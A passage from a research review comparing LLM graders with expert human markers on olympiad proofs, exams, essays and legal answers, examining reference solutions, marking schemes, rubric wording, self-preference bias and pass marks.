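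Adding the reference solution to the marking scheme reduced the error only for o3, and by an amount within the margin of error. But it raised every grader's average score, by 0.3 to 0.8 points. This brought o3, which was too harsh with the scheme alone, almost exactly into line with the experts, but made the four already lenient graders more lenient. A full solution may make it easier for a grader to fill in what a proof leaves out, though the experiment didn't test this.

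In *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark of non-technical questions about written cases, giving the grader the case solution also made little difference to agreement when it already had a marking scheme and some marked examples. The grader gave the same grade as human markers 86.5% of the time with the solution and 85.5% without it. Human markers agreed with each other 88.6% of the time.

For a strong model, the extra material corrects the level of the scores more than their order. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on comparing pairs, measures how well a grader ordered the three proofs of each problem. Adding both kinds of material raised it only from 0.44 to 0.50 for o3, but from 0.10 to 0.43 for DeepSeek-R1.

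Ma and colleagues compared o3's scores with both aids and with neither. On proofs worth 0 to 2 points, o3 without the aids was too generous by an average of 1.7 points. On proofs worth 5 to 7, it gave 0.8 points less than with them. So o3's scores moved towards the middle when it had nothing to measure progress against. Of the 20 proofs on which the two sets of scores differed most, 80% were polished arguments with a fundamental error. One proof of a Putnam problem relied on an inequality that fails for some values, and o3 gave it 1 point with the aids and 7 without them.

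The researchers also found that o3 without aids overscored proofs by 1.4 points on problems it could not solve well itself. They conclude that trouble solving a problem directly impairs a grader's judgement of partial progress. That is plausible, but proofs of those problems also tended to be poor, and o3 overscored poor proofs in general, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

### Whether the grader needs the experts' own scheme

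The graders in these tests used the same marking schemes as the experts, so some of the benefit could come from sharing the experts' decisions about points rather than from reading the proof better.

Ma and colleagues gave o3 the reference solution and a marking scheme different from the one the experts used. o3's error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 points with schemes that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written afresh from the same prompt, and to 1.20 with schemes that o3 had written. With the reference solution alone, the error was 1.33. Using a different scheme from the experts therefore eliminated more than half of the reduction in error that came from adding a scheme to the reference solution. The new Gemini schemes did not make o3 worse at ordering the proofs (tau was 0.52 instead of 0.50), which suggests that the added error came mainly from differences in how many points each step is worth.

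The rest of the benefit seems to be real. In *REFGRADER*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write its own rubrics, so it never saw the experts' schemes. They used two sets of human-marked proofs, one with 90 proofs of problems shortlisted for the IMO and the other with 385 attempts at the 2025 IMO and USAMO, from which they dropped most of the attempts that scored zero.

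In the full workflow, the model sorts known solutions by approach, finds the group closest to the proof it is grading, and breaks a solution from that group into main ideas and smaller steps. It then divides 7 points among the steps and grades the proof against this rubric. A shorter version gives the model the closest solution but omits the analysis and the rubric. The table gives the mean absolute error in points.

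| Grader | 2025 contests | IMO shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Plus the closest solution | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Plus a rubric derived from it | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| Rubric with more points for less obvious steps | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| Rubric with points for intermediate results | 1.26 | 1.20 |

On the 2025 contest proofs, the simplest grader was less accurate than giving every proof the average score, which would have produced an error of 1.87 points. It almost never gave a score below 3. Providing the closest solution barely helped, but providing rubrics did, even though Gemini had written them itself.

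Extra computation probably doesn't explain the gain, because averaging repeated runs of the same grader consistently helped with only one type of rubric. The gain may be larger here than with another model, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote all 90 shortlist proofs and the ProofBench results show that it grades its own proofs unusually leniently.

### How graders score their own family's proofs

Ma and colleagues grouped the scores of three graders by the model that wrote each proof. Each grader had the reference solution and the marking scheme.

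| Grader | Error (leniency) on o3's proofs | On Gemini's proofs | On DeepSeek-R1's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.12 (−0.37) | 0.78 (+0.31) | 0.99 (−0.07) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.23 (−0.09) | 1.62 (+1.42) | 1.18 (+0.45) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.18 (+0.23) | 1.43 (+0.96) | 1.50 (+0.99) |

Each grader made its largest errors on its own proofs. Gemini overscored its own by 1.42 points, while o3 underscored its own. These errors partly reflect differences in the graders' general leniency, and all three were relatively generous to Gemini's proofs. After a rough correction for both, each grader, including o3, still gave its own proofs 0.2 to 0.4 points more than expected. This bonus is small compared with the differences between graders, but it could change a close ranking of models if one of them is also the grader.

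### Instructions, repeated runs and staged grading

Ma and colleagues also compared their flexible and strict prompts with a minimal one. The flexible prompt treats the marking scheme as advice, the strict prompt enforces it, and the minimal prompt gives little instruction on how to use the material. All three graders had both aids.

| Grader | Flexible | Strict | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 (−0.01) | 1.10 (−0.30) | 1.04 (+0.17) |
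| o4-mini | 1.37 (+0.76) | 1.27 (+0.40) | 1.36 (+0.72) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 (+0.63) | 1.23 (+0.32) | 1.42 (+0.83) |

The strict prompt helped the two weaker graders and hurt o3. It lowered every grader's scores by 0.3 to 0.4 points, which helps a grader that is too lenient and hurts one that isn't. This is a simpler explanation than the one Ma and colleagues suggest, that a strong model can apply a grading scheme flexibly while a weaker one needs firmer guidance. The strict prompt also made all three graders slightly worse at ordering the proofs, so it doesn't seem to have improved their judgement.

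Grading in stages also helped some graders and hurt others. In a two-step version, the grader first decides whether the proof is correct and lists its errors, then uses that list to choose a score. This cut o4-mini's error from 1.37 to 1.25 points and DeepSeek-R1's from 1.36 to 1.30, but raised o3's from 0.96 to 1.07. All three graders also gave lower scores on average. In a three-step version, the grader scores the proof, criticizes its own assessment and then gives a final verdict. The criticism reduced o3's error slightly and increased o4-mini's, and the final verdict brought no improvement.

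Combining repeated runs gave a small but more dependable gain. Five runs of o3 had an average error of 0.98 points, and taking the median of the five scores for each proof reduced this to 0.93. The mean ranked the proofs best, but it put fewer scores within one point of the experts' than the median did (70% compared with 78%), probably because a mean is rarely a whole number. The researchers called the median of five o3 runs with both aids and the flexible prompt ProofGrader.

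### Choosing the best of sixteen proofs

A separate test measured whether graders could pick out good proofs, which their average error doesn't show. Experts scored 464 proofs written by o3, 16 for each of 29 problems from 2025, and each grader selected the proof it rated highest for each problem. ProofGrader's selections had an average expert score of 4.14 out of 7, compared with 2.48 for a grader that could only pass or fail proofs and 4.62 for perfect selection. ProofGrader therefore closed 78% of the gap between the other two scores.

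Much of that gap probably comes from the scale, because a pass-or-fail grader can't rank the proofs it passes. Comparing only graders that used the 0-to-7 scale is a better test of the reference material. Of these, ProofGrader chose best, followed by a single o3 run with both aids, o3 with the reference solution, and o3 with neither. The material therefore helps with selection as well as with the average level of scores.

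The mix of proofs also affects a grader's measured error. When two small models attempted 36 of the problems, about 70% of their proofs earned 0 points, and ProofGrader's error fell to 0.43. Most of these proofs were easy to mark, and giving every one of them 0 would have produced an error of only 0.85. GPT-4o's error was 2.46 even with both aids, so a marking scheme does not make every model an accurate grader.

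### Grading without any reference

Outside contests and courses, a grader often has neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models without either. Two were leading commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four were smaller models with downloadable weights. The models only had to classify each proof as fully correct or not. The proofs came from ProofBench, IMO-GradingBench and a third expert-marked collection.

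The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs that the grader passed and the share of flawed proofs that it failed. Guessing would score 50%. Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share of proofs on which a model gave the same verdict three times in a row was also up to 25 percentage points lower for the smaller models than for the commercial ones.

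The smaller models were less accurate than the commercial ones almost entirely because they passed more flawed proofs. They passed flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often, while the two groups' average rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. Some models repeated a faulty step with approval, and others filled in an argument missing from the proof, as Gemini 3 Pro did with high-school exam answers.

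The prompt could matter more than the model. A prompt requiring a strict check of every step lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points because the model rejected many correct proofs. In ProofBench, by contrast, instructions had the smallest effect of the factors tested. The two results are compatible if a marking scheme sets the grading standard and so reduces the effect of the instructions.

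Naik and colleagues then used a coding agent to look for better prompts. With a set of 12 prompts, GPT-OSS-120B, one of the smaller models, found the error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs using at least one of them. One prompt told the model to repair the proof and to fail it if it needed any repair. A grader that failed a proof whenever a single prompt raised an objection would reject too many good proofs, so the final version makes 12 calls with 8 different prompts and passes a proof if at least 8 of the calls pass it. On ProofBench, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. Putting all the questions into one prompt, or running the best single prompt 12 times, worked less well.

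The researchers conclude that checking proofs doesn't require frontier models. Their evidence supports this for a small model used with 12 calls and tuned prompts. It doesn't show that small and large models are equally good, because the researchers didn't test the commercial models with the same set of prompts, which might have improved their results too.

Grading is harder when the scale is finer and the errors are better hidden. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO and inserted errors meant to lose specific numbers of points. Experts marked the resulting 48 solutions, and two of the experts agreed with a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.76. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, the best of 14 models reached a kappa of 0.53. With both, the models' average kappa rose by only 0.06, and no model reached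 0.70.

GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B did worse with the reference material, and the researchers found that such models often failed to follow the solution and made things up. The material may have helped less here than in ProofBench because a solution with a planted error still closely resembles the reference. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the experiment covered only 48 solutions to six problems.

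### An exam study in which the model hardly mattered

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Jhen-Ke Lin, August 2026) reached the opposite result about models. Lin took 24 open-ended questions from three Taiwanese national exams, in subjects including Chinese, English, geography and physics. Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations then graded all the answers three times, along with an empty answer sheet and a sheet of official answers.

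Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores. Consistent differences in leniency between graders explained 0.2%, and graders' disagreements about particular answers explained another 4.3%. Increasing GPT-5.6 Luna's reasoning effort raised the scores of its own answers by 14% of full marks but hardly changed the marks it gave as a grader. Two more expensive models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave nearly the same scores as the cheaper ones.

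Lin then removed parts of the grading material for 12 of the questions. The intraclass correlation among the six graders was 0.880 with the criteria and the official answer, and 0.888 with the official answer alone, so the criteria made no measurable difference. Without either, the correlation fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7% of full marks. In this condition, more reasoning effort now brought a grader's scores closer to those it had given with the full material. The graders could still tell good answers from bad on one mathematics question and one civics question, apparently because they could work out the answers themselves. On the questions that they could check only against the official answer, the spread of scores shrank to about a third of its earlier size.

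No human marked any of the answers, so these figures measure agreement among model graders, not accuracy. Lin's two extra answer sheets are a partial check on accuracy. The graders gave the empty sheet 0 every time and the official answers 99% of full marks on average. This shows only that the graders can recognize a blank sheet and a perfect answer, while most disagreements with experts on proofs are about answers in between.

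The finding about criteria also rests on fewer than 12 questions. Three of the 12 were writing tasks for which the exam board had published no official answer. Without the criteria, the grader had only the question and the answer being graded for those three, so the comparison between an official answer alone and a full rubric rests on the other nine, only one of which was a mathematics question.

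### Wrong and incomplete references

If graders rely this heavily on a reference, its mistakes can affect every score. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues tested this in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), using 1,151 questions from UK school exams and university textbooks. GPT-3.5 had written the answers, and three people had marked them. Five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, graded the answers with no solution, with the correct one, and with a deliberately false one. Correct solutions reduced the graders' errors and false ones increased them. But even with false solutions, the graders ranked the answers much as the human markers did. They seem to have relied partly on the reference and partly on their own knowledge of physics.

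Other graders often ignore a wrong reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers to short factual questions with wrong ones. They counted a grader as accurate only if it followed the reference it was given, even when that reference was wrong. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the correct reference to 49.8% with a random wrong one, because it often rejected answers that matched the wrong reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Qwen3-30B's fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, while that of a version that reasons before answering fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%.

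The researchers treat this as a failure to follow instructions, which is right if the reference reflects a recent change in the facts. But if the reference contains a typo, GPT-4o's behaviour is more useful. The physics graders were also recent models, and they too deferred to false solutions. If newer models do follow references more faithfully, mistakes in official solutions will matter more as graders improve.

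An incomplete reference mostly makes graders too strict. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), graders that checked 624 factual answers against references wrongly rejected 66 and wrongly accepted 5, mostly because the references left out acceptable answers. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which criteria drawn from one expert's answer tended to turn that expert's particular choices into requirements.

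Adding a correct reference answer can make a grader less accurate. In one task in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a grader used a source article to find incorrect sentences. Its balanced accuracy was 0.77 with the article alone but about 0.62 with a reference answer added, because the reference led it to mark correct sentences as incorrect. On 500 pairs from a question-answering task, however, a reference answer raised balanced accuracy from 0.65 to 0.92. The results probably differ because a reference answer can be enough to check a short factual answer, whereas a longer text can be correct without containing the same statements as the reference.

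When no reference answer exists, a grader can write its own. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), graders that first answered the question themselves became much better at spotting wrong answers when their own answer was right, but they penalized correct answers when it was wrong. Self-written references are least reliable on the hardest problems, where graders most need help.

### Why the proof and exam experiments disagree

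Ma and colleagues conclude that the reference material matters far more than the instructions. They also conclude that the choice of model matters far more than the reference material, but their table only partly supports this. Five of their six graders are reasoning models. With no aids, the errors of those five ranged from 1.68 to 2.84 points. With the marking scheme, they ranged from 1.02 to 1.30, so the gap between best and worst shrank from 1.16 points to 0.28. DeepSeek-R1 with the scheme was also clearly better than o3 without it. Much of the remaining effect of the model comes from GPT-4o, the only grader that isn't a reasoning model.

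ProofBench shows a weaker version of the exam result, in which good reference material makes capable graders more alike. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) reports a similar pattern on 940 criteria that experts had also judged. Stronger graders agreed with the experts more often, but the improvement levelled off among the larger models.

Task difficulty probably explains much of the remaining difference between the two studies. The official answer accounted for nearly all of the improvement in agreement in the exam study, while the closest equivalent in ProofBench, the reference solution, accounted for fairly little. A grader can compare a geography answer with the official one almost point by point. A proof may take a different route from the reference solution, and even when it takes the same route, the solution doesn't show how much credit half the argument should get. Partial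 credit also mattered less in the exam study, where the answers earned about 87% of full marks on average. In ProofBench, even the best models scored 6 or more on fewer than 30% of the problems.

Newer models may also explain some of the difference. The exam graders date from 2026, and a cheap model from that year may be a better grader than GPT-4o. But recent models vary widely in how closely they agree with experts on proofs. Ospanov and colleagues gave four of them the same reference solutions, marking schemes and prompt, and took a majority vote over 16 runs. The weighted kappas with experts were 0.64 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 0.45 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.30 for Qwen3.5-27B and 0.28 for Kimi-K2.5. The planted errors make this test unusually hard, but the results are strong evidence against assuming that the exam result holds for olympiad proofs.

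Comparing graders only with each other can hide errors they share. With no aids, o3 and GPT-5 had almost the same error in ProofBench (1.68 and 1.71 points), and both were about a point too generous (0.92 and 1.03). A researcher who compared them only with each other could easily miss this and conclude that the choice between them doesn't matter and that neither needs a marking scheme. Similarly, removing the criteria from the exam questions could have moved all six graders away from human marks together without lowering their agreement with each other.

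The exam study therefore supports replacing an expensive grader with a cheap one on questions with a good official answer, but it does not yet support replacing a person. Testing whether a cheap grader could replace a person would take a fairly small addition to Lin's experiment, because the six configurations wrote only 144 answers in total. Experts could mark all of these answers, and the same cheap models could grade the ProofBench proofs under all four conditions.

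## Experiments on rubric wording and structure

The ProofBench and Taiwanese exam experiments added or removed the marking criteria all at once, so they don't show how to word a rubric. To test wording, researchers change only the rubric's text and keep the answers and human scores fixed. Most of these experiments use essays, summaries, conversations or legal analysis, but the effect of wording is easiest to see on a proof.

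### One criterion, three verbs

The last item in the ProofBench scheme for USAMO Problem 2 gives 2 points for the lemma that a polynomial with two neighbouring zero coefficients cannot have roots that are all real and distinct. Suppose three proofs each earn the other 5 points and differ only in how they handle this lemma. The first only asserts it. The second asserts it and adds "by Rolle's theorem". The third gives the argument. By Rolle's theorem, if a polynomial's roots are all real and distinct, so are the roots of its derivatives. But if the coefficients of xᵐ and xᵐ⁻¹ are both zero, differentiating m − 1 times leaves a polynomial divisible by x², so 0 is a repeated root.

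The table shows each proof's total score if the scheme gives the 2 points to a proof that "states", "justifies" or "proves" the lemma.

| What the proof says about the lemma | "States" | "Justifies" | "Proves" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts it | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Asserts it "by Rolle's theorem" | 7 | 5 or 7 | 5 |
| Gives the full argument | 7 | 7 | 7 |

With a pass mark of 6, the bare assertion passes only when the rubric uses "states". When the rubric uses "justifies", the proof that names Rolle's theorem passes if the grader counts naming a theorem as a justification and fails otherwise.

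The experts' scheme gives no credit for just stating a theorem, so using "states" in the rubric would make it more lenient than theirs. "Proves" is much closer, but a grader that interprets it literally might also require a proof of Rolle's theorem, which olympiad markers would normally accept as known. A clearer wording that keeps the experts' standard would be "derives the lemma from a standard result such as Rolle's theorem and shows how that result applies; naming the theorem is not enough". Having experts mark some borderline proofs would show whether this wording brings the grader's verdicts closer to theirs.

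Borderline cases like these are common in proofs written by models. Petrov and colleagues found that o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them trivial. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the mathematics evaluation platform MathArena, includes instructions for a model to write marking schemes that list common arguments earning 0 points, such as conjectures without proof. A grader can use such a list to score a bare assertion, but it doesn't cover the proof that names a theorem.

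### Examples, context and one call per criterion

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested several kinds of rubric edit on two sets of work that people had already scored. The first set was school essays on three writing tasks. Each essay had an overall score and separate scores for four or five criteria, such as organization and word choice. The second set was 250 chatbot responses to detailed instructions. Three experts had given each response an overall score and answered yes-or-no questions about whether it met each part of the instruction.

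The graders were GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, neither of which is a reasoning model. They scored the criteria in three ways: all in one call, one call per criterion, and one call per criterion with added examples and context. The examples were three scored answers, one high, one medium and one low. For the essays, the context came from the human raters' guidelines. The table shows the graders' agreement with the human raters as Kendall's tau, averaged over the 13 essay criteria.

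| Task and grader | All criteria in one call | One call per criterion | One call per criterion, with examples and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Essays, Llama | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Instructions, GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Instructions, Llama | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

Using one call per criterion made a large difference on the chatbot responses. When the graders answered all the questions in one call, they leaned heavily towards "yes". Huynh and colleagues call this confirmation bias, meaning that an early impression of an answer carries over to later criteria. On the essays, separate calls significantly improved Llama's agreement on 11 of the 13 criteria. GPT-4o's agreement improved significantly on six criteria and fell significantly on four.

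Examples and context significantly improved GPT-4o's agreement on all 13 essay criteria. For Llama, they improved agreement on two criteria and reduced it on three. They made little difference on the chatbot responses, perhaps because the examples there answered different instructions and so came with different questions. The researchers added the examples and context together, so the results don't show which helped GPT-4o.

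A separate test on the essays' overall scores suggests that scored examples help more when they explain the scores. The researchers cut the original rubrics' 10 to 18 scored essays to three. GPT-4o's agreement fell from 0.44 to 0.39 on one writing task and slightly on another, but rose slightly on the third. The examples for the first two tasks had explained why each essay earned its score, while those for the third had not. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this evidence is tentative.

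The evidence on rubric complexity is also indirect. Huynh and colleagues conclude that a more complex rubric tends to lower agreement. On the writing task with the most complex overall rubric, GPT-4o agreed with human raters better on most of the separate criteria than on the overall score. On the two tasks with simpler overall rubrics, it mostly agreed better on the overall score. But the three tasks also had different essays and raters, and the researchers did not vary rubric complexity alone.

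Whether the human experts agreed with each other mattered more than any of these edits to the overall rubrics, since an edit can't describe the experts' standard if they don't share one. GPT-4o's tau on the chatbot responses was 0.79 when all three experts gave the same overall score, 0.56 when two did, and 0.22 when all three differed.

For technical answers, the most promising rubric edit is to tell the grader about the experts' conventions. One of the essay guidelines says to score unfinished work on what the student completed. A similar note for a proof course could say which routine steps students may skip, because o3-mini was stricter about these than the teaching assistants. Examples are less certain to help. In the high-school exam study, two marked answers per problem helped the graders little. A marked proof shows how many points to deduct for one error, but the next proof may contain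 a different one.

### Splitting a rubric and putting the score back together

Huynh and colleagues combined the grader's separate criterion scores for each chatbot response by taking the share of "yes" answers. With GPT-4o, this share had a tau of 0.47 with the experts' overall scores, compared with 0.54 when the model gave an overall score directly. One likely reason is that the share gives every question the same weight, while people probably care more about some parts of an instruction than others.

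*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared several existing grading methods on four writing tasks. The table shows the quadratic-weighted kappa between GPT-4o-mini's scores and human scores for three of them.

| Task | Whole rubric, one score | One score per trait, then combined | Checklist questions, then combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
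| Essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Text written from structured data | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Scoring each trait separately helped on three tasks but made results much worse on summaries. Checklist questions clearly helped only on text written from structured data. The methods use different prompts, so splitting the rubric isn't the only difference between the columns. Still, the results fit the RAND experiments, in which GPT-4.1 did no better when it checked required points one at a time.

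Grading each criterion in a separate call is especially risky for proofs because the criteria depend on one another. Ospanov and colleagues note that a logical gap in a fundamental step usually lowers the score on several other criteria too. A grader given only the lemma item for USAMO Problem 2 can't apply the 3-point cap on proofs that stop after the pigeonhole step, and might award 2 points for a correct lemma in a proof that never shows why the lemma applies. Separate calls would therefore need a final step that applies the caps and deductions to the whole proof.

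### Clarifying a rubric without expert scores

If several graders disagree about a criterion, its wording may be ambiguous. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested having a model rewrite such criteria, using five graders: three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The strongest grader, Claude Opus 5.5 at low reasoning effort, also did the rewriting.

The editor split each rubric into short clauses, and the graders applied every clause to a set of practice answers. The editor then received the clauses that the graders disagreed on most often, along with the disputed answers and the graders' reasons. It rewrote at most half of the clauses in each rubric, up to a limit of five. Where possible, each new clause came with one answer that every grader had passed and one that every grader had failed. The editor received no human scores.

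Han and Kim added a control because any rewriting with examples might make graders agree more. The same editor, following the same instructions, rewrote an equal number of clauses chosen at random from those the procedure had not selected. The table shows results on 320 news summaries that the researchers had kept apart from the practice answers. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among the graders, and the tau between their average score and the experts' average measures agreement with experts.

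| Rubric | Agreement among graders | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Split into clauses, not rewritten | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Disputed clauses rewritten | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Other clauses rewritten | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Rewriting the disputed clauses made the graders agree more with each other, while rewriting other clauses, as a control, did not have the same effect. But the graders came no closer to the experts. The 95% interval for the change in tau runs from −0.037 to +0.021, so any improvement was small. Agreement with experts was slightly higher when the editor rewrote the other clauses, though that difference could be due to chance.

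The lemma criterion shows how this can happen. Suppose two of five graders accept "by Rolle's theorem" as a justification and three do not, so only 4 of the 10 pairs of graders agree. All 10 pairs will agree if the editor rewrites the clause to say either that naming a theorem is enough or that it is not. If the experts require the full argument, the stricter version raises the number of graders who match them from three to five, while the lenient version lowers it to zero. The editor can tell from the graders' disagreement that the clause is ambiguous, but not which reading the experts intended.

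Han and Kim therefore suggest using disagreement among graders to find unclear clauses, and using a few human scores or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. This could take little effort for a marking scheme, because its author could settle each disputed clause with a short answer.

The procedure had no clear effect on either kind of agreement in two other datasets, one of medical conversations and one of chatbot dialogue. The medical test was weak because the editor changed only 5 of 34 criteria, and those 5 applied to 15% of the items. Han and Kim also had the editor rewrite whole rubrics once. They gave it no information about disagreements and told it not to add requirements. This changed agreement with people by less than 0.01 on all three datasets. By contrast, ResearchRubrics, a benchmark for research agents, reported lower agreement when a model expanded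 its criteria.

### Reworded, reordered and reversed rubrics

Ideally, rewording a rubric without changing its meaning would not change the scores. Hong and colleagues gave graders each rubric in its original form, in reverse order, and in a paraphrase. The results of methods that worked directly from the rubric's text tended to shift more than those of the researchers' own method, RULERS. In RULERS, a model converts the rubric once into a fixed checklist and must support its judgements with evidence from the answer, such as short quotations. A statistical step then uses 200 human-scored answers to convert the results to the human scale.

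The researchers ran this test only with GPT-4o-mini. Their main experiments also used GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, but none of these is a reasoning model, so the study doesn't show how sensitive current graders are to rewording.

Some of the paraphrases also changed the standard slightly. In the researchers' example, "completely logical" became "flawless reasoning". The difference hardly matters for an essay, but an olympiad proof with a small gap can still earn 6 points, even though its reasoning isn't flawless. A grader that lowered its score after such a change might be applying the rubric correctly. RULERS would also be hard to use on olympiad problems, because each problem has its own marking scheme and few have 200 marked proofs (ProofBench has three per problem).

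When a criterion's meaning is reversed, the verdict should usually change. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, had a model reverse criteria from HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, and checked the results by hand. The grader's verdict flipped as expected for only 16.8% of answers written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama. In most of the remaining cases, the grader marked the answer as failing both the original criterion and its opposite.

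The only grader in this study was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. Bagaria and colleagues tried no stronger grader, so their results can't support their claim that the findings do not reflect a limit of model capacity. Some of the double failures may be correct grades. For example, an answer that never mentions emergency care fails both a criterion that requires recommending it and the opposite criterion, which requires advising against it.

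A second test avoids this problem by keeping the criterion fixed and changing the answer. For each of 493 criteria, a model wrote one answer meant to meet it and one meant to violate it. The grader passed the good answer and failed the bad one in 37.7% of pairs, and did the reverse in 17.8%. A grader that tossed a coin for each answer would produce each of these results in 25% of pairs, so this grader was better than chance but too unreliable to use.

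Newer graders can also misapply negative criteria. Before their main experiment, Han and Kim tested a HealthBench criterion that an answer meets only if it does not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer made up entirely of questions should fail, then recorded the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna made the same mistake with its reasoning turned off. The test used one criterion and an artificial example, but rubric writers can easily guard against the mistake by writing "the answer works with the information given" instead of "the answer does not ask questions", and by stating which output means a pass.

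### Adjusting a rubric to match a lawyer

Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026) revised a rubric twice in *LEGALSCOPE* while comparing its scores with a lawyer's. Their benchmark includes 276 prompts based on Chinese court judgments, each asking for an argument for or against the court's decision on one issue. GPT-5.5 scored the answers from 0 to 4 on three criteria: whether the cited law was relevant, whether the answer kept to the given facts and the assigned side, and whether the conclusion followed. The table converts these scores to a 0–100 scale. The last two columns cover the same 200 answers under each rubric.

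| Rubric | Average score, all answers | Share of scores that were 3 or 4 | Grader's average, 200 answers | Lawyer's average, 200 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 77.3 | 79.8% | 76.8 | 75.5 |
| Strict | 58.0 | 40.0% | 56.3 | 75.5 |
| Final | 73.0 | 70.2% | 71.3 | 75.5 |

Under the checklist, fluent answers scored well even when they ignored important constraints. This ceiling effect left little room to separate the strongest models. The strict rubric lowered the scores, but it was harsher than the lawyer's standard and sometimes penalized an ordinary omission almost as heavily as a failure to answer. Strict instructions also made some proof graders too harsh, including o3 in the tests by Ma and colleagues.

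The final rubric keeps severe limits for specific faults and otherwise allows partial credit. An answer that cites no law gets 0 for citation but can still earn some credit for its argument. An answer that argues for the wrong side gets 0 for keeping to the task and at most 2 for its argument. The caps in the ProofBench scheme similarly tie a large loss of points to a particular fault instead of asking the grader to be strict in general.

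Of the three rubrics, the checklist produced the average score closest to the lawyer's. Its average was within 1.3 points, while the final rubric's was 4.2 points too low. The argument for the final rubric is that it should separate good answers from bad ones more accurately. Testing that would require comparing individual scores under both rubrics with the lawyer's.

Even with the final rubric, the grader agreed poorly with lawyers on individual answers. Two lawyers scored 280 answers, and the researchers did not use the second lawyer's scores to revise the rubric. The grader's scores correlated at only 0.31 with the lawyers' average, although the correlation was 0.70 when scores were averaged for each AI system. Random variation in scoring is unlikely to be the main cause of the poor agreement. When the grader scored 200 answers five times, the weighted kappas between runs averaged 0.76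 to 0.87, depending on the criterion. The lawyers agreed less closely with each other, with kappas of 0.56 to 0.68, but they still shared a fair amount of judgement that the grader missed.

Some of the disagreement depended on which model wrote the answer. GPT-5.5 gave GPT-5.4 Mini's answers an average of 92 points, while the lawyers gave them 77. It gave Gemini 3 Flash's answers an average of 71, while the lawyers gave them 83. The lawyers' scores cover only ten prompts, but GPT-5.5 may give higher scores to the style of models from its own family. If so, raising or lowering the rubric's overall standard wouldn't help, because GPT-5.5 scores one model too high and the other too low.

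## Experiments on scales, pass marks and combined verdicts

A rubric defines how an answer earns points, but whoever uses the scores must still choose a scale, a pass mark and a way to combine several verdicts. Changing some of these choices requires no new grading, yet it can turn close agreement with experts into poor agreement.

Suppose an expert and a model grader score the same ten proofs from 0 to 7:

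| Proof | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grader | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The grader's score is always within two points of the expert's, and is half a point too lenient on average. The next table applies the same pass mark to both sets of scores.

| Pass mark | Expert passes | Grader passes | Same verdict | Kappa |
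|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 of 10 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 8 of 10 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 3 | 5 | 8 of 10 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 8 of 10 | 0.38 |

Kappa falls by more than half between the lowest pass mark and the highest, although the scores themselves don't change. At a pass mark of 7, the expert and the grader each pass two proofs, but they have only one in common.

The same can happen with real scores. In the audit by Hasan and colleagues, the verdicts of GPT-5.6 Sol and the olympiad medallists had a kappa of 0.90 with a pass mark of 5. The published counts give a kappa of 0.57 with a pass mark of 6 and 0.48 with a pass mark of 7, because the grader was often harsher than the medallists.

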